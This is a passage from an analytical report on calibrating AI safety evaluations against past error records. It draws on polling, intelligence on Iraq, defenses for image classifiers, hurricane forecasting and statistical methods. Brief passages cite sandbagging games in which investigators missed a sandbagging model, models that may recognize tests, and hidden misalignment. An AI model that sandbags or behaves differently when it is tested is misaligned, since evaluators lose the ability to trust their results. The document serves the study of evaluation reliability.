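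If the turnout explanation is right, a polling method that suited one electorate can be a poor choice for the next, which is a problem for anyone choosing a method by its record. In 2024, Pasek and colleagues found that pollsters who predicted turnout from voter records or detailed models did somewhat better than those who relied on what respondents said. Two years later, relying heavily on voting history was apparently a disadvantage.

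### Size and direction in the polling record

After 2016, Kennedy and colleagues described the direction of polling errors as "tantamount to a coin flip." Polls overstated Democratic support again in the next two presidential elections. Three errors in the same direction are weak evidence that the direction is predictable, because three tosses of a fair coin land the same way a quarter of the time, and the midterms showed no such pattern.

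In August 2026, *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?* (Morris, 2026) argued against adjusting polls for their past lean, because such predictions can work for a while and then fail. Shifting the final House polls 2.7 points toward Republicans to correct for their 2024 lean would have reduced the Democrats' predicted lead from nine points to 6.3 and increased the error from about five points to almost eight.

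The size of the error was easier to predict. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the two-party vote was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error implied.

They also measured coverage, which is how often stated uncertainty bands contain the true value. A 95% band should contain it 95% of the time. The polls' bands contained it 73% of the time in Senate races, 74% in governors' races and 88% in presidential races. The stated margins usually allowed only for the chance error of random sampling, not for errors in reaching people or predicting who would vote.

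Taking more polls removes only part of this error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls of the same race shared an average error of about two points. If *b* is the shared error, *s* is the typical size of the rest and *n* is the number of polls, the average of the polls has a typical error of

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With *b* = 2 and a total error of 3.5 points for a single poll, *s* is about 2.9. Averaging ten polls reduces the typical error to 2.2 points. If the polls shared no error, it would fall to 1.1 points.

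The polling record supports using past errors to widen AI evaluators' uncertainty ranges, but shifting their estimates only when something keeps pushing errors in the same direction. Weak elicitation pushes errors in one direction in capability tests, but forecasts of misbehavior have no equally clear source of one-sided error. The five large underestimates in OpenAI's simulation all came from one release, so they resemble polling misses in a single election, which share a national error.

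Pollsters can check their estimates against the vote count within weeks, but most AI safety judgments never get such a check. In this respect, the analogy is too favorable to AI evaluation.

### Intelligence on Iraq

US intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. They knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but after the war, inspectors found a much larger effort than the agencies had expected. It included electromagnetic separation, an old way of enriching uranium that analysts had not thought Iraq would use.

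Analysts then became more willing to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, because they knew Iraq had hidden a major program from them. They also had less evidence after UN inspectors left the country in 1998.

In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The agencies, which had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, had now overestimated them.

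Two official US inquiries looked for the causes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report criticized a shared presumption that the weapons programs existed. It also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty in the earlier ones. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb blamed poor sources and untested assumptions in its 2005 report. It treated the surprise of 1991 as one influence on analysts, alongside Iraq's long history of deception.

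In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis accepts much of this criticism but doubts that better analysis would have produced the right answer. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had obstructed inspectors and was enduring severe sanctions, so it was reasonable to think he was hiding something. Jervis thinks careful analysts should have reached a similar conclusion with much less confidence. The actual analysts also failed to seriously consider that Saddam might have disarmed while wanting Iran to believe he hadn't, an example of an unconceived alternative.

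Foreign intelligence services that had not made the American mistake of 1991 also generally believed that Iraq had illegal weapons, so that mistake was probably not the main reason for the American belief. It more plausibly explains some of the American analysts' overconfidence and their reluctance to accept that a lack of evidence might mean Iraq had no such weapons, but one case is not enough to tell how much.

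The reversal shows the cost of responding to a miss by lowering the standard of proof. Suppose analysts score the evidence on a scale where countries without a weapons program average 0 and countries with one average 1, and the scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The analysts report a program whenever the score exceeds a threshold:

| Evidence | Threshold | Programs missed | False alarms |
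|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Original | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| Better, so that countries with a program average 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. The investigators in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging games faced a similar problem when they flagged all three benign models and still missed one sandbagger.

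Erring toward caution may be right when missing a danger would be catastrophic, but evaluators should then describe the result as a precaution, not as a finding that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did this when it treated GPT-6 Astra's biological capability as High. The comparison with Iraq is limited because AI evaluators can run a model thousands of times and freely change its circumstances. Analysts in 2002 had no way to run such tests, and a hostile government controlled much of what they saw.

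### Defenses for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Changes that a person would hardly notice can make it mislabel a picture, so researchers have proposed many defenses and tested them against simulated attacks.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that hindered the usual attacks without making the classifier much more secure. With new attacks, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

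In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended that researchers state exactly what an attacker can do, design attacks specifically against their own defense, and release their code so that others can try to break the defense. They also suggested basic checks. For example, an attack that can change the picture without limit should always succeed, and if it doesn't, the test is faulty.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 newer defenses and defeated them all, even though the developers had tried to attack their own work in the recommended way. Researchers could therefore follow the general advice and still overlook an attack that defeated their defense. Tramèr's team had chosen the 13 as instructive examples, so the result does not mean that every defense of the period was broken.

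The recommendations included looking for the best attack but could not specify which attack that was. A developer who has spent months building a defense may also have trouble finding its weakness. Researchers have since found similar problems with defenses for language models by designing attacks for each particular defense.

This history most closely resembles AI evaluations of safeguards, where real attackers will also adapt. It is a weaker guide to capability tests of a cooperative model, although a single new method can overturn a negative result in those tests too.

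### Hurricane track forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm's center will be up to five days ahead, then measures how far away the storm actually was. In round numbers, the average error of its three-day Atlantic forecasts has fallen as follows:

| Decade | Average three-day error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 350 to 400 |
| 1980s | A little over 300 |
| 1990s | Slightly under 250 |
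| 2000s | About 150 |
| 2010s | A little over 100 |

Forecasters made many corrections over this period. They gained better satellite data and computer models, and learned to combine several models' predictions. New errors kept appearing, as in polling, but the forecasters' errors were smaller on average. A forecaster in 2015 who assumed the error rate of the 1970s would have been far too pessimistic.

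The Hurricane Center also uses its record to show how uncertain a new forecast is. Its familiar forecast cone comes from a simple calculation:

1. For each forecast period, such as one, two or three days ahead, staff collect the errors of the center's official forecasts from the previous five years.
2. They find the distance that two-thirds of those errors did not exceed.
3. They draw a circle with that radius around each predicted position of the new storm.
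4. The cone is the area that the circles cover as they move along the predicted track.

Staff repeat the calculation before each season, dropping the oldest year and adding the latest. They don't need a theory about where the errors come from to draw the cone, because the past errors include the effects of bad data, imperfect models and human judgment. They also don't adjust the cone for direction. The circles are meant to contain only two-thirds of the errors, so a storm outside its circle doesn't by itself mean the method failed.

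A rolling window adapts with a delay. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve both north–south and east–west, and every season has the same number of forecasts. If errors suddenly doubled, the old circles would contain only 24% of storm positions in the first season. Once that season entered the window, the circles would grow by 14% but contain only 30% of positions. If errors halved instead, the circles would be needlessly large for several years. The method is therefore safest when accuracy improves or changes gradually, and most misleading just after a sudden drop in accuracy.

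That is a serious limitation for AI evaluators. A five-year window ending in December 2026 would include models from before ChatGPT. A window of a few months would be more relevant, but it would contain few confirmed errors, mostly about the capabilities that are easiest to re-test.

### Why the outcomes differed

The four fields differ in how soon people discover their errors, whether the thing they measure stays the same, whether anyone reacts to the measurement, and how far different methods share errors:

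| Field | Time until the error is known | Stability of the target | Reaction to the measurement | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | Days or weeks, but only at elections | The electorate changes each time | Some voters avoid pollsters or misreport their past vote | About two points per race |
| Iraq | Years | The program changed in secret | Iraq hid information | Agencies shared sources and assumptions |
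| Image classifiers | Whenever someone finds a better attack | Each defense is new | Attackers adapt to the defense | Researchers relied on similar attacks |
| Hurricane tracks | Up to five days | The physics stays the same | None | Models share some data and assumptions |

Fast feedback helps, but it isn't enough. Pollsters learn the exact result within weeks, and they still struggled, partly because they get few independent tests. Pasek and colleagues had 611 late poll results for 2024, but all of them came from one election, with one pattern of turnout. Only six national general elections took place from 2016 through 2026. By contrast, the Hurricane Center forecasts many storms in a single season, and knowing one storm's track does little to help predict whether the next will go left or right of its forecast.

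Stability matters because a correction helps only as long as it remains correct. A better model of the atmosphere in 1995 was still useful in 2005, but a better model of the 2024 electorate was out of date two years later. Even with stability and fast feedback, progress can be slow. For about two decades from 1990, forecasts of a hurricane's strength improved much less than forecasts of its track, although the same forecasters received equally fast feedback on both. Strength depends more on small-scale processes near the storm's core, which were harder to observe and simulate.

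When people react to a revised method, they can undo the correction or turn it into a new error, as in Lucas's example of inflation and unemployment. Storms don't react to forecasts, but voters can refuse to answer polls, Iraq could hide documents, and an attacker can study a published defense. These problems are harder to notice when methods share errors, because their agreement looks like confirmation. The narrower spread of the 2024 polls was a poor guide to how far polls could miss in 2026.

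AI evaluation partly resembles each of these fields. Capability tests are most like hurricane forecasts when evaluators can soon re-test the same model with better tools, since the model stays fixed. The resemblance weakens with each new model, which may need a larger budget or respond differently to the same setup. Tests of conduct are more like polls, because developers train models on similar situations and models may recognize a test. Safeguard tests resemble the work on image classifiers. Broad judgments that catastrophic risk is "very low" resemble the intelligence on Iraq, because feedback is scarce and several lines of evidence rest on the same assumptions.

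Some revisions should therefore earn trust faster than others. Evaluators can find out within weeks whether a new token budget or grading program works by trying it on models they have already tested. A new method for ruling out hidden misalignment could go years without a clear success or failure, and the absence of known failures during that time would be weak evidence that it is accurate.

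## Statistical methods for using an error record after a change

Engineers, forecasters and bank regulators have developed statistical methods that correct an old error record for what has changed. With these, an evaluator who has revised a method need not ignore the old record or assume that errors will continue at the old rate. Each correction needs particular data and assumes that something has stayed the same.

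### Reliability growth

Engineers who develop a new machine test it, look for the causes of its failures, make repairs and test it again. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces the mathematics of this process to a 1964 study by Duane of complex aircraft accessories. Duane plotted the total number of failures against total test time, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

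*N*(*T*) = *μT*^*β*

Here *N*(*T*) is the number of failures up to test time *T*, *μ* sets the scale and *β* is the slope of the line. The failure rate at time *T* is *μβT*^(*β*−1), which falls over time if *β* is less than 1. Common causes of failure tend to appear first, so early repairs usually bring the largest gains.

For AI evaluations, *T* could be the number of evaluations carried out. Suppose *μ* = 2 and *β* = 0.5. The first 25 evaluations then produce ten failures, and the next 75 produce another ten. The average failure rate over all 100 is 20%, but the rate at the end is 10%. Under a power law, the current rate is always *β* times the average so far, so the average makes a steadily improving evaluator look worse than they now are.

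To fit the curve, an evaluator needs to know when each failure happened and how many evaluations took place between failures. The evaluator must also assume that nothing changes apart from the repairs. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures and then test at high temperatures. The system may fail more often in the second test even though it has fewer faults. New AI models change the test conditions in a similar way.

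The council's panel accepted growth curves for planning tests and, if their assumptions held, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, and it expected validation to regularly show that the curves fail beyond the very near future. An evaluator can therefore use a power law to check whether the failure rate has been falling, but should not use it to predict the failure rate of next year's models.

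### Giving credit for repairs

Crow, who had turned Duane's pattern into a statistical model in the 1970s, also developed a method for projecting the failure rate after a round of repairs. The method treats each cause of failure separately and does not assume that past improvement will continue.

Let *r* be the failure rate during testing and *h* the part of it due to causes that testing has not yet revealed. Known causes then account for *r* − *h*. If repairs remove a share *d* of the failures from known causes, the new rate is

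(1 − *d*)(*r* − *h*) + *h* = (1 − *d*)*r* + *dh*

Repairs leave the unseen part *h* unchanged because nobody can repair a cause they haven't found. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* makes the same point about repairs that engineers delay until after a test. *h* is also the rate at which further testing reveals new causes.

The US Defense Department's handbook *MIL-HDBK-189C* calls *d* the fix effectiveness factor. It is usually below 1 because engineers rarely eliminate a cause completely, according to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*. The handbook separates causes that engineers intend to repair from those they will leave alone, for which *d* is zero. AI evaluations have both kinds of cause. For example, Meta did not correct the lack of tools in CyberSecEval 3.

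Engineers usually get *d* from expert judgment or from earlier repairs. The National Research Council warns that the subjectivity of these values limits how much a projection can prove. AI evaluators could instead compare how often a cause produced failures before and after past repairs, but that comparison tends to overstate how much the repairs helped. Suppose a cause produces failures in 5% of evaluations on average, and evaluators notice it after an unlucky run of eight failures in 100. Even if their repair does nothing, they should expect only five failures in the next 100, so the repair will appear to have removed 38% of the failures.

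### Estimating the causes nobody has seen

The projection also requires a value for *h*, which concerns causes that have never appeared. Crow estimated it from the causes that had appeared, by fitting a second power law to the times when they first did. The Good–Turing estimate is simpler and requires no curve fitting. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), it grew out of their work on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

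The estimate is

*h* ≈ *s*/*n*

where *s* is the number of causes seen exactly once and *n* is the number of evaluations, including those that did not fail. To see why it works, imagine setting aside one evaluation and asking whether its failure would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new only if its cause appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of evaluations with such a failure is therefore a good guide to the chance that the next evaluation will reveal a new cause.

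If cause *i* produces a failure in a share *pᵢ* of evaluations, the expected failure rate from causes that have not appeared in *n* evaluations is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all causes. The expected value of the estimate *s*/*n* is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *s* is the number of causes that appeared exactly once. The second sum is slightly larger, so the estimate is on average a little too high.

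*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends *s*/*n* to software developers as a conservative bound for release decisions. However, its simulation shows that the estimate is conservative only on average. With 20 equally common defects and 25 user reports, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples, although it averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. A developer has only one sample, so a conservative bound requires adding a margin to the estimate.

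That margin can be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*, which for 100 evaluations means a typical error of about eight percentage points.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has drawn 100 conclusions, and re-tests have shown that 20 of them were wrong. Two causes account for 15 of the failures, and the other five each have a cause seen only once. The evaluator then repairs all the known causes, and earlier repairs suggest that *d* is about 0.7. With *r* = 0.20 and *h* = 5/100 = 0.05, the projected failure rate is

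0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

Based on the old record, the estimated failure rate for the revised method is therefore 9.5%. An evaluator who left out unseen causes would take 30% of the old rate and get 6%. *MIL-HDBK-189C* calls the corresponding level of reliability the growth potential, which a system reaches only when testing has revealed every repairable cause and engineers have repaired them all.

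New models may also bring causes that could not have appeared in the old record. If these produce failures in a further share *c* of evaluations, and causes rarely overlap, the projected rate becomes (1 − *d*)*r* + *dh* + *c*. The table shows how it depends on *d* and *c*:

| Share of known failures removed (*d*) | No new causes | New causes add 5 points | New causes add 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
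| 0 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.7 | 9.5% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Even perfect repairs leave a failure rate of 5%. With *d* = 0.7, new causes of failure that add ten percentage points cancel almost all the benefit of the repairs, so the overall rate stays near 20% even though each repair worked about as well as expected.

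The Good–Turing estimate gives no information about *c*, because it assumes that the next evaluation comes from the same population as the earlier ones. An evaluator could estimate *c* from past generations of models by counting the failures whose causes first became possible with each generation. This estimate would be very rough, because there are only a few generations to use.

The projection also rises when evaluators choose not to repair a cause. Suppose four of the 15 repeated failures came from a token limit that the evaluator keeps to compare models. Those four failures count in full, and the projected failure rate, excluding new causes, is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.3%.

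Chance also makes the projection uncertain. If the number of causes seen once follows a Poisson distribution, observing five is compatible with an unseen rate of about 2% to 12%. With *d* = 0.7 and no new causes, the projected rate could then be between 7% and 14%, even before allowing for uncertainty in *r* and *d*. In 2015, the National Research Council knew of no standard confidence bounds for such projections, but it thought resampling or Bayesian methods could supply them.

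The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the causes. If a stricter definition gave 12 of the 20 failures a cause that no other failure shared, *h* would rise to 0.12 and the projection to 14.4%. The rule that two failures share a cause only if the same concrete measure would have prevented both is useful here because it groups failures by what a repair can prevent.

The example requires a complete count of evaluations, which hardly any AI evaluators publish, and it assumes that re-tests found every failure. Hall (2008) developed projections for pass-or-fail trials like these, whereas engineers usually measure continuous running time.

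### Deciding when testing has gone on long enough

A developer who watches *s*/*n* during testing and stops when it looks low is likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives an upper bound on the unseen rate that remains valid whenever the developer stops. The paper reports a test of the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. At a 95% confidence level, the bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials.

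The guarantee requires a lot of data. The chance of an unseen failure started at only about 15%, but showing that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A developer can collect that many sessions with one AI system, but nobody has a record of 3,000 safety conclusions that have been checked against later evidence.

The bound can also allow for a change in the mix of tasks if the developer knows how much more or less common each task will become. No bound would work if failure rates could change arbitrarily between sessions, because past sessions would carry no information about future ones. The bound treats all failures alike, so a low chance of meeting a new failure does not mean the expected harm is low.

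*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to cover situations that appeared too few times in the data, as well as those that never appeared. This suits AI evaluation, where one or two successful tests under a given condition are rarely enough to trust the method under that condition.

### When the new method is probably no worse

Sometimes an evaluator cannot estimate *d* but is fairly confident that the revision did no harm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a technique for such cases. The evaluator states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs. Zhao and colleagues applied it in 2020 to systems that had replaced older ones or moved to a new environment.

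Suppose the old method was wrong 20% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the most pessimistic case consistent with this, the new method has a 90% chance of being exactly as bad as the old one and a 10% chance of always being wrong. The probability that its first conclusion is wrong is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 28%, which is higher than the old rate even though the evaluator thinks the new method is probably no worse.

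The worst-case estimate improves quickly with evidence. If the new method's first conclusion turns out to be correct, the method can't always be wrong, and the most pessimistic estimate of the chance that its second conclusion is wrong falls to about 22%. That estimate can't fall much below 20% without evidence of improvement, because the evaluator claimed only that the new method is no worse than the old one. The 90% is the weak point, and it needs support from something like a trial on models whose abilities are already known.

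### Recalibrating forecasts

The methods described so far estimate how often an evaluator will be wrong. Recalibration instead corrects the evaluator's own probabilities. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues noted in *Recalibrating software reliability models* (1990) that no model of software failures predicts accurately in all circumstances. They therefore used a model's past forecasts to estimate how its predictions relate to the truth, and adjusted its next forecast accordingly.

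Suppose a model forecasts how long a program will run before it next fails. For each of the last 50 failures, the analyst finds the time by which the model gave a 20% chance of failure. If the forecasts were accurate, about ten failures should have happened before that time. If 20 did, the forecasts were too optimistic, and the analyst should treat the model's next "20%" as 40%. Repeating this for every percentage produces a curve, called a u-plot, that converts the model's probabilities into corrected ones. In simulations by Brocklehurst and colleagues, the corrected forecasts were better.

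An AI evaluator could do the same by stating the chance that a re-test will overturn each finding that a model lacks a skill. This requires numerical forecasts and known outcomes, and Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" risk provide neither.

Recalibration can correct a bias only if the bias persists. When evaluators change their method, the u-plot still describes the old method's errors. They can reduce this problem by running both methods on the same cases for a while. *New ways to get accurate reliability measures* (Brocklehurst and Littlewood, 1992) describes a way to compare two forecasting models that would suit this overlap period. For each observed outcome, the analyst divides the probability the new model gave it by the probability the old model gave it, then multiplies the ratios together. If the new model gave 40% to each of five outcomes and the old model gave 20%, the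 product is 2⁵ = 32 in favor of the new model. A few cases can therefore provide useful evidence about which method forecasts better, even if there are too few to draw a new u-plot.

### Intervals built from past errors

Single-number forecasts need a different correction. Forecasters can use the size of their past errors to put an interval around the next forecast, as the Hurricane Center does with its cone. Kaack, Apt and colleagues tested this in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), using the US Energy Information Administration's yearly forecasts of 18 quantities, including oil production, coal prices and electricity sales.

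They built intervals from errors made up to 2002 and tested them on forecasts published from 2003 to 2014. For each quantity, they compared four ways of describing the uncertainty:

| Method | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|
| Bell curve centered on the forecast, with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Bell curve centered on the forecast, with the spread of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
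| Past errors themselves, including any bias | 2 |

The winning method is also simple. If the standard deviation of past errors at a given time horizon is 10%, a 95% interval extends about 20% on either side of the forecast. Kaack and colleagues calculated separate intervals for each horizon because forecasts further ahead have larger errors.

Correcting for past bias usually made the forecasts worse, with coal production and household energy use the only exceptions. As with the election polls, past errors predicted the size of future errors better than their direction.

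The agency had changed its models over the years, and the energy market had changed too, so the old errors came partly from methods no longer in use. The bell curve based on those errors still did significantly better for almost every quantity than the agency's own high and low scenarios, which contained the true value only 14% of the time. The scenarios were a weak comparison, however, because the agency had not meant them as probability ranges. Kaack and colleagues also had only about 30 yearly forecasts, and they warn that the results may not apply to future data.

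For AI, this method requires pairs of figures, such as a model's first score and its later score with better elicitation. The pairs should come from similar tests. For example, the gain GPT-4 Turbo got from Naptime's tools is a poor guide to the error in a test that already includes such tools.

### The Basel multiplier

Bank regulators use a risk model's past errors to decide how much extra capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Under the Basel Committee's international banking standards, a bank can use its own model to estimate a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count the exceptions, the days in the past year on which the bank lost more than that. The more exceptions there are, the larger the multiplier they apply to the model's estimate of risk.

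The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Application guidance* contains the scheme that dates from 1996, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* contains the current one, effective from 2023:

| Exceptions in 250 trading days | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
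| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The current multiplier is half the old one and applies to a different risk measure, but the penalties are almost unchanged as percentages. They come from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results are normally distributed, the loss that covers 99% of days is about 1.14 times the loss that covers 98%. Multiplying the old base of 3 by 1.14 gives roughly 3.4.

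The committee uses graduated penalties because exceptions are an unreliable signal. An accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, while a model that covers only 97% of days has four or fewer in about 13% of years. When a model has five to nine exceptions, supervisors presume a penalty is due unless the bank shows that its model is sound, so the burden of proof is the opposite of Roush's.

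Supervisors also consider what caused the exceptions. A mistake in the bank's calculations is more serious than a burst of market volatility that almost no model would have predicted. Ten exceptions during a sudden change in the markets may all have the same cause, and the committee says that in extraordinary cases a supervisor might require only that the bank update its model quickly. The committee also encourages banks to calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had held the same investments all day. This calculation separates errors in the model from changes in what it was measuring, much as re-testing the same AI model does.

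AI evaluators could copy Basel's graduated penalties, but they lack the 250 outcomes a year that banks have. With only ten outcomes, a method that covers 97% of cases would have no exceptions 74% of the time, compared with 90% for a method that covers 99%. Ten outcomes without an exception are therefore almost no help in telling the two methods apart. The largest penalty, a 33% increase, would also be far too small for errors like the ones in Meta's tests. In the worst cases, Basel supervisors can forbid a bank to use its model.

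### Intervals that adapt after each outcome

Ordinary conformal inference sets the width of a forecast interval from past errors. For a target miss rate of 10%, the interval is just wide enough to have contained about 90% of past outcomes. This works if new cases resemble old ones, but the true miss rate can drift far from 10% if they don't. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method for data that change in unknown ways, which adjusts the interval each time the forecaster learns an outcome.

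The adaptive version keeps the target fixed at *α* but builds each interval with a working miss rate *αₜ*, which it updates after every outcome:

*αₜ*₊₁ = *αₜ* + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and *γ* is the step size. With *α* = 0.10 and *γ* = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.005, which narrows the next interval. Nine hits therefore offset one miss, which matches the target miss rate of 10%.

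Gibbs and Candès proved that after *T* outcomes, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*)

where *α*₁ is the starting value. The proof is short. The working rate can never move more than one step below 0 or above 1, because an interval with a negative working rate includes every possible value and can't miss, while one with a rate above 1 is empty and always misses. Too many misses would push the working rate below its lower limit, and too few would push it above its upper limit. The result therefore holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the evaluation method and the models both change.

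In a test on stock-market volatility, Gibbs and Candès aimed for 90% coverage. The adaptive intervals stayed close to that target, but intervals with a fixed working rate failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The test used years of daily data and a step size of only 0.005.

AI evaluators have far fewer outcomes. Suppose an evaluator starts at the 10% target, uses a step size of 0.05 and learns 24 outcomes. The guaranteed maximum deviation is

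(0.90 + 0.05) / (24 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79

The theorem therefore guarantees only that the miss rate is between 0% and 89%, which is practically no information. The actual miss rate could still be close to 10%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Guaranteeing a deviation of at most five percentage points would take 380 outcomes.

A larger step size improves the guarantee but makes the intervals less useful. With a step of 0.5, the maximum deviation after 24 outcomes falls to about 0.12. However, a miss on the first outcome would lower the working rate from 0.10 to −0.35, and the next eight intervals would include every possible value, making them useless for deciding whether to release a model.

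The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole sequence, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. An evaluator's intervals could have a miss rate of exactly 10% if they missed the first result for every new model and then covered the results for nine minor updates. The misses would come just when a release decision depended on the interval. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses part of this problem by adjusting the step size automatically and giving bounds on coverage over shorter periods, but its method still needs outcomes before it can adjust.

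OpenAI's misbehavior forecasts are among the most promising candidates for the method because the company learns the true rates after each release. It made 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, and at that pace it would have 380 outcomes after 19 releases. But the 20 outcomes from each release become known at about the same time, so the company could not use the first few to correct the intervals for the rest.

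## Setting uncertainty bands on a current safety evaluation

An uncertainty band is the range in which an evaluator expects the true value to lie. For a safety decision, the band has to allow for more than chance, because many past evaluations went wrong for other reasons, such as missing tools or too few attempts. An evaluator can build the band in layers, starting with chance and then adding an allowance for each further source of error:

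| Layer | What data can estimate | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How much the score would vary if the model tried again | Very little |
| Choice of tasks | How much success varies from task to task | Whether the tasks resemble the real danger |
| Elicitation | Gains in past re-tests and gains from larger budgets | Which of those gains apply to the new test |
| Test versus use | Gaps between tests and real use for earlier models | How far the new model differs from them |
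| Causes not yet seen | The share of past failures with a new cause, given a full record | Nearly everything, without such a record |

An invented example shows how the layers add up. A developer tests whether a model can carry out a certain kind of network attack. Its staff choose ten tasks and give the model six attempts at each, and it fails all 60. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could succeed in 20% or more of such attempts.

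### The bound after zero successes

Many evaluators skip even the first layer. Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

The usual error bar is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for a success rate *p* over *n* attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the range runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is the extreme case of a general problem with small tests. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

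A better method is to find the highest true success rate, *p*, at which 60 failures in a row would still be plausible. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound is 4.9%. For *n* failures in a row, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which here gives 5%.

For tests with some successes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian version starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After *S* successes in *N* attempts, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. Both methods give an upper end of about 6% for zero successes in 60. This is higher than 4.9% because these intervals split the 5% error allowance equally between the two ends, while the first bound puts all of it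 at the upper end. Either a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval is reasonable for a safety decision if the evaluator states which one it is.

For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo similarly advises, based on simulations, avoiding intervals built by resampling the results and choosing methods whose real coverage is slightly above the stated 95%. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Ten tasks would fall below that limit however often the model attempted each one, so the following calculations can support only tentative conclusions.

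### Repeated attempts and the choice of tasks

The 4.9% bound treats the 60 attempts as independent, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a correction for this from the social sciences. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

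Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are scores on two different questions from the same group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar grows. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages. *evalci* (2026) provides software for these calculations.

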